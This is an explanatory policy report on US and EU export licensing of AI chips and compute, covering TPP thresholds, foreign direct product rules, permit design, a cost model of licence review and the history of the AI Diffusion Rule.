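# Licensing AI chip and compute exports: how strict to make the rules, and how to treat existing operations

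## How does an export licence for AI chips work?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods need no licence. Governments require one mainly for weapons and for dual-use goods, which are civil products that also have military uses. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send China the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI), along with the computers that contain them, and it has since extended the requirement to many other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and writes the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

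Export licensing combines rules that decide which transactions need a licence with policies for judging applications. These can be so loose that few sellers have to apply, or so strict that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance that it expects to refuse applications. The United States changed how strict they were several times between 2022 and 2026, and each tightening raised the question of how to treat factories and data centres that companies had built under looser rules. These choices matter well beyond the United States because US companies design most of the leading AI chips and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover many chips made in foreign factories.

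In a hypothetical order, a manufacturer in Taiwan wants to sell a hundred servers, each with eight H100s, a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia launched in 2022. The buyer is a data-centre operator in Malaysia whose parent company is headquartered in Beijing. BIS tells exporters that five types of fact determine their obligations, beginning with what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. Following BIS's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), the seller checks in order whether the EAR cover the item, whether the control list names it, whether that listing and the destination together create a licence requirement, and whether an exception lifts the requirement. Separate prohibitions, tied mostly to the user or the use, can apply even to an item that could otherwise be exported without a licence.

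### Do US rules cover a server made in Taiwan?

The EAR regulate exports, which take an item out of the United States; re-exports, which take it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change who uses it, or for what purpose, within a single foreign country. A Malaysian company that sells its old servers to another company in Malaysia may therefore need US permission. Renting out computing time traditionally counted as none of these. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR. BIS repeated that view in 2014 and narrowed it only in November 2026.

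The hundred servers never pass through the United States, so their shipment to Malaysia is a re-export only if US law covers them. It does so through the foreign direct product (FDP) rules, which extend the EAR to certain goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) says the agency applied these rules to AI chips because many of the chips that the United States wanted to control came from manufacturers outside the country that relied on American tools.

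BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two tests for advanced computing. Under the product test, the chip or computer must meet the performance limits on the control list. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product (a plant with one essential machine of that kind is enough). The destination test originally covered only goods bound for China or Macau. It now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the surrounding rules in November 2026. The H100 comes from a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment, so the servers pass both tests. The seller must then go through the remaining questions to find out whether it needs a licence.

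### Is the item on the list?

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes falls into a catch-all category, EAR99, and most EAR99 goods can be exported without a licence. The two entries that matter most for AI are 3A090, which covers high-performance chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and related equipment that contain them. (The leading digit is the category, 3 for electronics and 4 for computers.) Many servers also have features, such as encryption, that place them under another entry. BIS therefore added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries, so that the chip controls still apply to servers classified there if they contain controlled chips.

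Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends chiefly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

"Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in the data, but TPP excludes that gain. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the same chip works about twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP hardly changes. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a chip's rating doesn't depend on which bit length its maker quotes. If different bit lengths do give different results, the highest result counts.

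Paragraph 3A090.a covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. An applicant must report the combined TPP of all the chips in each export item, according to the EAR text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules, as of August 2026. For eight hundred H100s, the total is about 12.7 million.

### Where the thresholds came from

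BIS created both entries in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them by China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces. The agency's fear was that advanced chips would improve Chinese weapons design, including for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and would support mass surveillance. AI came into the argument as one of the things that made the chips useful for those ends. By November 2026 the stated aim was more direct. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes its purpose as undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips, though it still gives military and intelligence uses as the reason. (That document speaks of "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips,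 because an executive order had replaced the term "AI".)

Under the 2022 thresholds, 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both high processing power, at the level now written as a TPP of 4,800, and fast links to other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with the links slowed to about 400 gigabytes per second and the main processing power unchanged. Both were legal to sell to China without a licence. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a seller could have supplied the same computing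 power as a larger number of small chips, each below the limit. The same revision extended the licence requirement from China to several dozen other countries, to make it harder to buy through a third country. Companies can still design chips to fit under a published threshold, and a large restricted market gives them a strong reason to do so. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits.

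### Where is it going, who will use it, and for what?

A listed chip needs a licence only for certain destinations. BIS sorts countries into groups, and chips under 3A090 need a licence for three of them: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). On 19 November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully exported item reaches an unauthorised user or is put to an unauthorised use. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the transaction. The operator in the example has a parent in Beijing, so the exemption does not apply, and the hundred servers need a licence because of their destination alone.

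The servers would have needed a licence anyway because of the buyer. Since 17 November 2023, a licence requirement has applied to advanced chips for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. The same servers would need a licence if the Beijing group's subsidiary were in Japan, where an ordinary Japanese buyer needs none. In May 2025 BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The announcement left unclear which older requirements survived, and some exporters came to doubt that this one was still in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed it in guidance on 31 May 2026. The seller must also check the buyer against BIS's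 lists of named parties, above all the Entity List, which can impose a licence requirement on goods that anyone else in the same country could buy without one.

A licence can also be required because of what the item will be used for, whatever its destination. This is called an end-use control. The October 2022 rules included one for supercomputers in China, and the November 2026 rule added another for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The new control's threshold is 12 million TPP, the same unit used in the chip entries, and the eight hundred H100s in the example just exceed it. The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts with other customers and later supplies Chinese ones above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original sale.

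### What the seller has to know

The shipping papers usually show the destination, but ownership and use are harder to see from outside, and a buyer may lie about them. The EAR deal with this through the concept of "knowledge", which is wider in law than in ordinary speech. Besides certainty, BIS's published definition includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids finding out the facts. A seller who suspects that the Malaysian operator is buying for someone in China, and deliberately avoids asking, may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

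This wording has been in the EAR since 1996. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, it targets wilful blindness, as the same standard does in US foreign bribery law. Enforcers have recently relied on it more. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson 2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with a maker of chip-design software over exports to China. BIS's part of the settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable, as well as what it actually knew. BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances that should make sellers suspect that goods may be headed for the wrong user, use or place. It added eight more in December 2024.

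Even so, a seller who investigates honestly and is fooled by a good cover story does not have knowledge, so a control that depends on knowledge will not stop the sale. A licence requirement based on destination does not have this weakness at the point of sale. Since November 2026, a Malaysian-owned buyer of H100s has needed a licence however respectable it looks, so officials see the transaction before the chips move. The drawback is that they also have to review every innocent transaction.

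### Exceptions and the review policy

A seller who needs a licence may still avoid applying if the sale fits a licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship under stated conditions. The exceptions for AI chips have always been narrow. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists only three that remained available under the new China controls in October 2022, for purposes such as replacing parts and supplying government users. The AI Diffusion Rule created several more. When BIS formally rescinded that rule in November 2026, it removed most of them but kept one for chip manufacturing, as Morrison Foerster notes. None of these exceptions covers a commercial sale of new servers to a data centre with a Chinese parent, so the seller in the example has to apply. BIS consults other departments before it decides on the application.

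The published review policy sets the starting point for that decision. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The policy for Chinese buyers changed in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and H100 both fall within these limits. But the change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and only if the applicant meets a list of conditions. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports and to sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

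The hundred servers face a presumption of denial if the seller ships them from Taiwan to the Malaysian subsidiary. If the seller shipped the same servers from the United States to the parent company in Beijing, and met the conditions, officials would consider the application on its merits. It is odd that the rules can be stricter for a shipment to Malaysia than for one to China, but there is some logic in it. The conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before export, which a shipment from Taiwan would bypass.

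The choice of policy also affects how many sellers apply. BIS expected the January change to add about a hundred applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when there is no presumption of refusal. A count of refusals therefore understates what a strict policy prevents, because it leaves out sales for which the seller never applied.

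## What can a government vary when it designs a licensing gate?

A licensing gate is the set of rules that determine which transactions need a licence and how officials judge applications. A presumption of denial is one rule a government can include. The government also chooses what triggers the licence requirement and what a seller may do without applying. It can attach conditions to a permission and limit how long it lasts. It also decides who has to prove what, and whether a seller may ship if the licensing office never replies.

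### What triggers the requirement?

A licence requirement can depend on the item, the destination, the user, the user's headquarters, the end use or the quantity, and US chip rules have used all six. The performance threshold in entry 3A090 concerns the item, the country groups concern the destination, the rule for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies concerns the headquarters, and the Entity List concerns the user. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one batch of Entity List names from six countries. BIS required a licence for every item subject to the EAR and announced a presumption of denial, with a few exceptions for goods such as food. The November 2026 control on data centres combines end use with quantity. It excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users,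 because BIS did not see the same threat in them.

A license requirement can also depend on who owns the buyer. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to any business in which they held 50% or more, so a listed company could no longer buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule was in force for six weeks. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that the United States suspended it in exchange for China's suspension of new controls on rare earths. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

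Companies that only just meet a licensing trigger have a reason to change so that they no longer meet it. Nvidia redesigned chips to do this, and a listed company could sell down its stake in a subsidiary to 49%. A data-centre operator could spread its Chinese customers over several sites, each below the limit. BIS anticipated that move. Morrison Foerster explains that the 12 million TPP threshold therefore applies to the combined total of data centres that share resources and balance workloads as one system.

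A government can also require licences very broadly and then exempt the trade it doesn't need to review. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set out the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any user in any country, and added new exceptions for destinations that BIS considered safe. One reason BIS gave was that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. An ordinary sale to Japan might have needed no application under either the old rules or the new ones, but the new ones would have required the seller to make sure that it met the conditions of an exception.

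### General and specific permits

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places government permissions on a line from exemption to prohibition. General permits are near the exemption end. An agency defines a category of activity in advance, and anyone whose activity fits may go ahead with little or no paperwork unless the agency withdraws its approval. Specific permits are near the prohibition end. An applicant submits facts about one project and may not begin until officials approve it. A very light general permit can look like an exemption, but unlike with an exemption, the agency can attach conditions, demand information and pull a particular project back for closer scrutiny.

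Export controls span most of the range from lenient to strict. Some goods need no licence, and for others the seller only has to notify the government. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS applied the notification approach to some chips just below its 2023 thresholds, through an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A general licence is open to everyone who qualifies. As part of the 2025 exchange, China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, graphite and several metals to US users and their suppliers. Squire Patton Boggs considers that this effectively removed some controls China had maintained since 2023.

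A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign recipient that officials vet once so that sellers can ship listed items to it without applying each time. BIS extended the programme to data centres in 2024, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the agency presented it as a way to replace many individual licences with one general authorisation. For everyone else, officials may judge individual licence applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial.

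According to Biber and Ruhl, the right type of permit for an activity depends mainly on how much harm it could do, both in each instance and across many small instances combined, and on how much the instances differ. They recommend general permits when harm and variation are both low, specific permits when both are high, and intermediate forms when only one is high.

AI chips fit this scheme a little awkwardly. H100s are much alike, so nearly all the variation is among buyers. Most buyers pose little risk, and a few pose a great deal. Biber and Ruhl's rule therefore favors specific permits, at least in countries where both kinds of buyer are common. But individual review helps only if officials can tell which buyers are risky, and front companies are set up to conceal that.

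Other considerations can also favour general permits. Specific permits have high fixed costs, which burden small firms most, and companies usually find a permit easier to get once they have obtained one before. On this reasoning, individual licensing of chips favours large cloud companies over new entrants. It also takes officials' time on every application, while a general permit requires most of the work at the start, when the agency has to establish that the whole category is safe enough. Biber and Ruhl warn against choosing a general permit for one reason alone, especially if that reason is political resistance to anything stricter.

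That warning matters because agencies can draw the category too widely. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests and General Permits* (2016) accepts that a general permit makes sense for a neighbourhood power line with one pole in a wetland, but doubts that an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long is a small-scale activity. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept Biber and Ruhl's theory but argue that in practice agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse general permits. Two of the three are lawyers at an environmental advocacy group. The equivalent danger with chips is that officials write a general licence for "data centres" with small commercial sites in mind, and a company then uses it for a cluster large enough to train a leading AI model.

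An agency can also leave a broad prohibition in place and not enforce parts of it. Biber and Ruhl object that this leaves companies very uncertain about what they may do. BIS came close to this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. This caused the kind of confusion among exporters that Biber and Ruhl object to.

### How the European Union divides the work

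The European Union (EU) uses general and specific permissions side by side for dual-use goods. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) gives figures for 2024:

| Type of authorisation | Who may use it | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One exporter, for one end user or consignee | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global | One exporter, for one or more items and destinations | about 2,100 at most | €36.5 billion |
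| EU general | Any exporter that meets the published conditions | 89,388 | €9 billion |
| National general | Any exporter that meets one member state's conditions | 23,406 | €1 billion |

The number of global authorisations is the total of 133,470 minus the other types, so it may include a few permissions of other kinds. The entries for general authorisations count how often exporters used them. Member states supply those figures voluntarily, so the true numbers may be higher.

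EU001, which covers ten destinations including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, accounted for 99% of the use of EU general authorisations. China was the largest destination for individual authorisations, with 36% of their value. The EU thus lets most routine trade with close partners proceed on published conditions and gives much of its individual scrutiny to sales to China. Member states reported 487 refusals in the year, about one for every 38 individual licences they granted.

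Global authorisations fall between the other types. To qualify, an exporter must submit an internal compliance programme, a set of procedures for checking its own sales. Officials then rely on the exporter to screen individual buyers. The VEU programme also replaces repeated applications with one vetting, but BIS vets the recipient rather than the exporter. Vetting exporters makes sense if the main danger is careless selling, but a buyer that passes chips on may still fool a well-run exporter.

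Broader permissions also leave a government with less information about exports. In the EU, global authorisations account for 47% of the value authorised, but the Commission can't break that trade down precisely by item or destination. Biber and Ruhl count this loss of information among the main drawbacks of general permits, since applications help an agency see where risks are building up. On the other hand, a government can withdraw a general permission from a whole country in one step. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* notes that the EU removed Russia from the scope of its general authorisations in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

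### Conditions, duration, proof and silence

A government can attach conditions that let it approve a sale it would otherwise refuse. The January 2026 policy on sales to China sets conditions on testing, supply and quantity, and some of its conditions govern what the buyer does after delivery. BIS requires the receiving data centre to screen its customers and the applicant to list remote users with ties to China or any of seven other places. These conditions protect against misuse only if someone checks that they are met, which is harder once the chips are abroad.

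Permissions also differ in how long they last. When BIS introduced its 50% ownership rule, it issued a temporary general licence for some of the affected transactions. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts 50 Percent Rule* (2025), this "very limited" licence ran for 60 days and, for destinations such as China, Malaysia and Singapore, was available only for certain joint ventures. In the EU, individual and global authorisations last up to two years, and those for large projects can last four, according to the Austrian Ministry of Economy, Energy and Tourism's *Export Dual Use*.

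A short licence term makes it easy for a government to change its mind. Biber and Ruhl cite general permits under the US Clean Water Act, which expire after five years. The agency can let one lapse without any procedure, but revoking one early may require a public hearing. However, a licence is worth much less to a company if it ends long before a factory or data centre has paid for itself. This is one source of the pressure to exempt existing operations from new rules.

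The burden of proof determines who loses when the facts are unclear. To penalise a seller for a sale that needed a licence only because of the buyer's intentions, BIS has to show what the seller knew. The January 2026 policy puts the burden on the applicant, who must certify, with supporting data, that the exports will not delay orders from US customers. An application with neither the required certifications nor a commitment to supply them before export goes back to a presumption of denial.

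BIS also puts the burden of proof on factories that make or package chips for other companies. If certain advanced chips come from a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, it presumes they are controlled data-centre chips, and the factory must overcome that presumption before treating them as anything else. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent company is in a country for which data-centre chips need a licence. A designer in one of those countries may now find it hard to prove that its chips are harmless, even when they are.

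The rules must also cover what happens when the licensing office doesn't answer. An exporter who needs an individual licence has to wait, so a delay has the same effect as a temporary refusal. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a notice-of-intent system, a company tells the agency its plans and may go ahead unless the agency stops it. EU general authorisations leave officials even less room to delay. Where a member state required exporters to register before first using one, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) made registration automatic and gave the authority ten working days to acknowledge it. An understaffed office will therefore delay honest trade under individual licensing and let dangerous trade through under a notice system.

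### When is it worth reviewing applications?

Officials who judge licence applications cannot be sure which buyers are honest and which are diverters (buyers who plan to pass chips to unauthorised users), because both submit similar papers. The best policy depends on how well officials can tell them apart, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, and 5% of them come from diverters. Each diversion does $100 million of harm, each honest sale is worth $5 million, and each review costs $0.2 million. Losses are measured against a perfect outcome in which every honest buyer gets the chips, no diverter does, and nobody spends anything on review.

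If the office approves everything, 50 diverters get chips and the loss is 50 × $100 million, or $5,000 million. If it refuses everything, 950 honest sales are lost and the loss is 950 × $5 million, or $4,750 million. If it instead reviews each application, and catches 60% of the diverters but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest buyers, the 20 diverters it misses cost $2,000 million, the wrong refusals about $238 million and the reviews $200 million. The total is about $2,438 million, roughly half the loss from either blanket policy.

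The general formula for the loss per application is:

loss = p(1 − c)H + (1 − p)wB + r

p is the share of applicants who are diverters, c is the share of diverters that officials catch, and w is the share of honest buyers that officials wrongly refuse. H is the harm from a diversion, B is the benefit of an honest sale, and r is the cost of a review. The table gives the total loss for 1,000 applications, in millions of dollars, when 5% of applicants are diverters and when 1% are.

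| Policy | 5% diverters | 1% diverters |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuse everything | 4,750 | 4,950 |
| Review that catches 60% of diverters | 2,438 | 848 |
| Review that catches 10% of diverters | 4,938 | 1,348 |

When 5% of applicants are diverters, weak review is worse than refusing everyone, because the office pays for the reviews and 45 of the 50 diverters still succeed. When 1% are diverters, it is worse than approving everyone. Review has to catch about 14% of diverters to beat blanket refusal in the first case, and about 45% to beat blanket approval in the second. So the best gate depends on how well reviewers can tell diverters from legitimate buyers, and they need more skill when diverters are rare. If they lack that skill, the government does better with a simple rule. With these values for harm and benefit, blanket refusal is better than blanket approval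 when more than one applicant in 21 is a diverter.

Shifting the burden of proof to applicants means that officials approve fewer diverters but refuse more honest buyers. Suppose that officials catch 90% of diverters but also refuse 40% of honest buyers, who can't produce enough evidence that they are safe. If 5% of applicants are diverters, the loss is $2,600 million, slightly more than under ordinary review, which catches 60% of diverters. If 10% are diverters, the loss is $3,000 million, compared with $4,425 million under ordinary review. A heavy burden of proof is therefore easier to justify for groups of buyers in which diverters are common.

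Well-chosen triggers can reduce the loss without making reviewers any more skilful. In the 5% case, suppose that a visible fact, such as where the buyer is headquartered, divides the applicants into a group of 800 with 8 diverters and a group of 200 with 42. If the office gives the first group ordinary review and refuses the whole second group, the loss falls from $2,438 million to $1,468 million. But the office also refuses 158 honest buyers because they fall in the second group, and the saving lasts only until diverters learn to look like members of the first.

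The model leaves out deterrence. Some diverters won't apply if they expect scrutiny, so even a review that catches few of them may keep many away. If the weak review in the 5% case deterred half the diverters from applying, and they had no other way to get chips, the loss would fall from $4,938 million to about $2,683 million. But review can also deter honest buyers, and the office's records don't show the lost benefit of their purchases.

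It also leaves out substitution. A diverter whose application is refused may smuggle chips, rent them or buy from a Chinese manufacturer, in which case the refusal prevents less than $100 million of harm. An honest buyer may turn to a foreign supplier and lose little, but the US seller still loses the sale. BIS partly accounts for foreign substitutes in its end-use controls on supercomputers and chipmaking, under which it reviews applications case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function.

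The harm is the hardest number to defend. Nobody can reliably put a dollar value on what a batch of chips contributes to a weapons programme or to mass surveillance, and the harm may not add up batch by batch, since a hundred small diversions might together make possible a training run that no single one could. The benefit is also uncertain. BIS argued in the *Framework* that foreign developers with access to many chips might find useful applications that US firms would miss, a gain not counted in sales figures. If each diversion does $50 million of harm instead of $100 million, and 5% of applicants are diverters, approving everything would lose $2,500 million, slightly less than weak review would, while refusing everything would still lose $4,750 million.

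## Should every country face the same gate?

A buyer's country is one of the easiest facts about it to check, and US chip rules have relied on it from the start. Before 2025 the rules were fairly crude: data-centre chips needed a licence for China and several dozen other countries, while ordinary buyers elsewhere could order as many as they liked. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS replaced these rules with the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement to every country, with exemptions that depended on where the buyer and its parent company were and how much computing power the buyer wanted. The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone had to comply, and began negotiating chip sales with individual governments instead.

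### How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its earlier controls on the assumption that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military. For the rest of the world, it was concerned with quantity. Training a leading AI model takes a very large cluster of chips, so a country can have plenty of chips for ordinary purposes and still be unable to train one. BIS wanted the largest clusters to stay where it thought theft and diversion were least likely.

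The rule divided destinations into three groups. BIS continued to presume denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. The most favoured group had 18 members: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), as well as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps against diversion, and because it expected companies there to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The middle group had well over a hundred countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states.

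Companies from the 18 partners could keep buying under a licence exception. A French company, for example, had to certify that it would not pass the chips to a prohibited user or a company from outside the 18, or rent such a company enough computing power to train a leading model. BIS asked to see the certificate only if the buyer was receiving chips totalling 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. The exception depended on where the parent company was based as well as the buyer's own address, so the French subsidiary of an Indian company could not use it.

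Buyers in the middle group could obtain chips in several ways, and BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

| Route for the middle group | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
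| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | up to 100,000 |
| National VEU, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National VEU, per company per country, late 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| National VEU, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The small-order exception was meant for buyers such as universities and small companies. The exporter had to sell directly to the final owner, who had to certify that it was still under the annual limit. The exporter also had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. According to the hardware site 3DTested, orders under the exception did not count towards the national allocation.

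A company that wanted more could apply for a licence. BIS presumed approval until the licences it had granted for a country reached that country's allocation, after which its policy was to refuse. Each application needed a purchase order or equivalent contract, which made it harder for companies to reserve allocation they might never use. The default allocation was the same for every country in the group, so India's was no larger than Luxembourg's.

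A limit set in TPP also allows fewer chips as chips improve. The GB300, Nvidia's leading data-centre product of 2025, has a TPP of roughly 60,000 per processor, nearly four times the H100's. A country's allocation would have covered about 13,000 GB300s, and the small-order exception about 450.

### Larger allowances for vetted data centres

The largest allowances went through the VEU programme for data centres. BIS had opened it only in October 2024, to operators in countries where exports required a licence, except D:5 countries. The AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into national and universal versions and required the owner of the chips to apply. If a different company operated the chips, both needed VEU status.

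Companies from almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries could become national VEUs. The limit for each national VEU rose every quarter because BIS expected the clusters used for leading models to keep growing. BIS forecast the size of those clusters and set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind. The limits would have held companies further back than BIS intended if clusters had grown faster than it forecast. They would have allowed clusters that BIS meant to prevent if growth had been slower or developers had found ways to train with less computing power.

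These limits applied to each company separately and did not count towards the national allocation. Three national VEUs in one country could together have had the equivalent of 960,000 H100s by 2027. The figure of 50,000 therefore restricted only companies that BIS had not vetted, though critics often took it as a cap on a whole country.

Universal VEU status was for companies from the United States and the 18 partners. One approval covered data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as the company gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. In return, the company had to keep no more than 25% of its computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

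For a US company with the equivalent of a million H100s, that meant at least 500,000 in the United States, no more than 250,000 in the middle group, and no more than 70,000 in any single middle-group country. Once the company reached the 7% limit in Malaysia, it would have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each additional chip there. The percentages let American cloud companies expand abroad but tied that expansion to construction in the United States and allied countries.

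### Objections before the rule took hold

The BIS rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply and until January 2026 to meet some security requirements. BIS said companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it. Chips shipped in the meantime still counted towards the allocations, which reduced the incentive to rush orders. The delay also gave the new administration, which took office on 20 January, almost four months to decide whether to enforce the rule at all.

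Industry and US partners and allies used that time to protest, and Morrison Foerster notes that their protests preceded the decision not to enforce the rule. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, and the European Commission objected as soon as BIS announced the rule. A data-centre operator in Warsaw would have faced limits that a competitor in Berlin would not, although both are in the same single market.

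BIS had partly addressed this in the rule. Most buyers would never come near the limits, and a government could double its country's allocation by giving assurances that it would protect the chips. This answers the complaint about quantity better than the complaint about rank, because BIS had still put Poland, a NATO ally, in the same group as countries with no defence commitments to the United States.

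Nvidia argued in January 2025 that the rule would control widely available technology and weaken America's lead by sending customers elsewhere. That danger was serious only if Chinese manufacturers could spare many good chips for export, in which case the limits would have helped them win customers who might never come back. If they had few to spare, most disappointed buyers would have waited or rented from an American cloud company, and the United States would have lost little.

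The cloud companies' position was more mixed. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis recall that the rule would have routed most purchases through a handful of US cloud companies. Those companies were the most likely to become universal VEUs. Yet in February 2025 Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the quantity limits on the middle group of countries while keeping the security standards. It argued that customers there would doubt their future supply and turn to China. Smaller cloud companies had a different reason to object, because the fixed cost of vetting would have been a bigger burden for them.

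Some supporters thought the rule was too loose. The AI developer Anthropic backed it in comments to BIS in April 2025 but wanted a lower small-order limit, because smugglers could split a large purchase among several buyers. Thirty front companies buying 1,700 H100s each could obtain 51,000 in a year, slightly more than a country's allocation for three years. The rule guarded against this mainly through the buyers' own certificates and the notices that exporters sent to BIS. Those notices might have revealed a pattern, but only if BIS staff had time to look for one.

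The rule would have created work. Exporters would have had to collect certificates, add up the TPP of their orders and file a separate application for each country with an allocation. BIS would have had to vet data centres, keep running totals for well over a hundred countries and review the allocations every year with three other departments. But the exceptions would have spared most ordinary purchases an application, and vetting a data centre once takes less effort than judging every shipment to it. The system never operated, so nobody knows whether these savings would have outweighed the added work.

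### Eighteen months on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, whose policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered because an agency normally has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one, and BIS had not done so.

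Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun a process and had told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected that argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that a blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Congress could then have used a special procedure to overturn the policy. The decision did not make BIS start enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

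Exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied because the AI Diffusion Rule had overwritten them with a worldwide one. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. Exporters were also unsure about the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which BIS did not reaffirm until May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap in the controls had ever existed. The article raises the possibility that Chinese companies bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during this period, but that is weak evidence that many did. Whether many did would also be hard to settle from enforcement records, since a company that believed it needed no licence had no reason to apply for one or to hide the sale.

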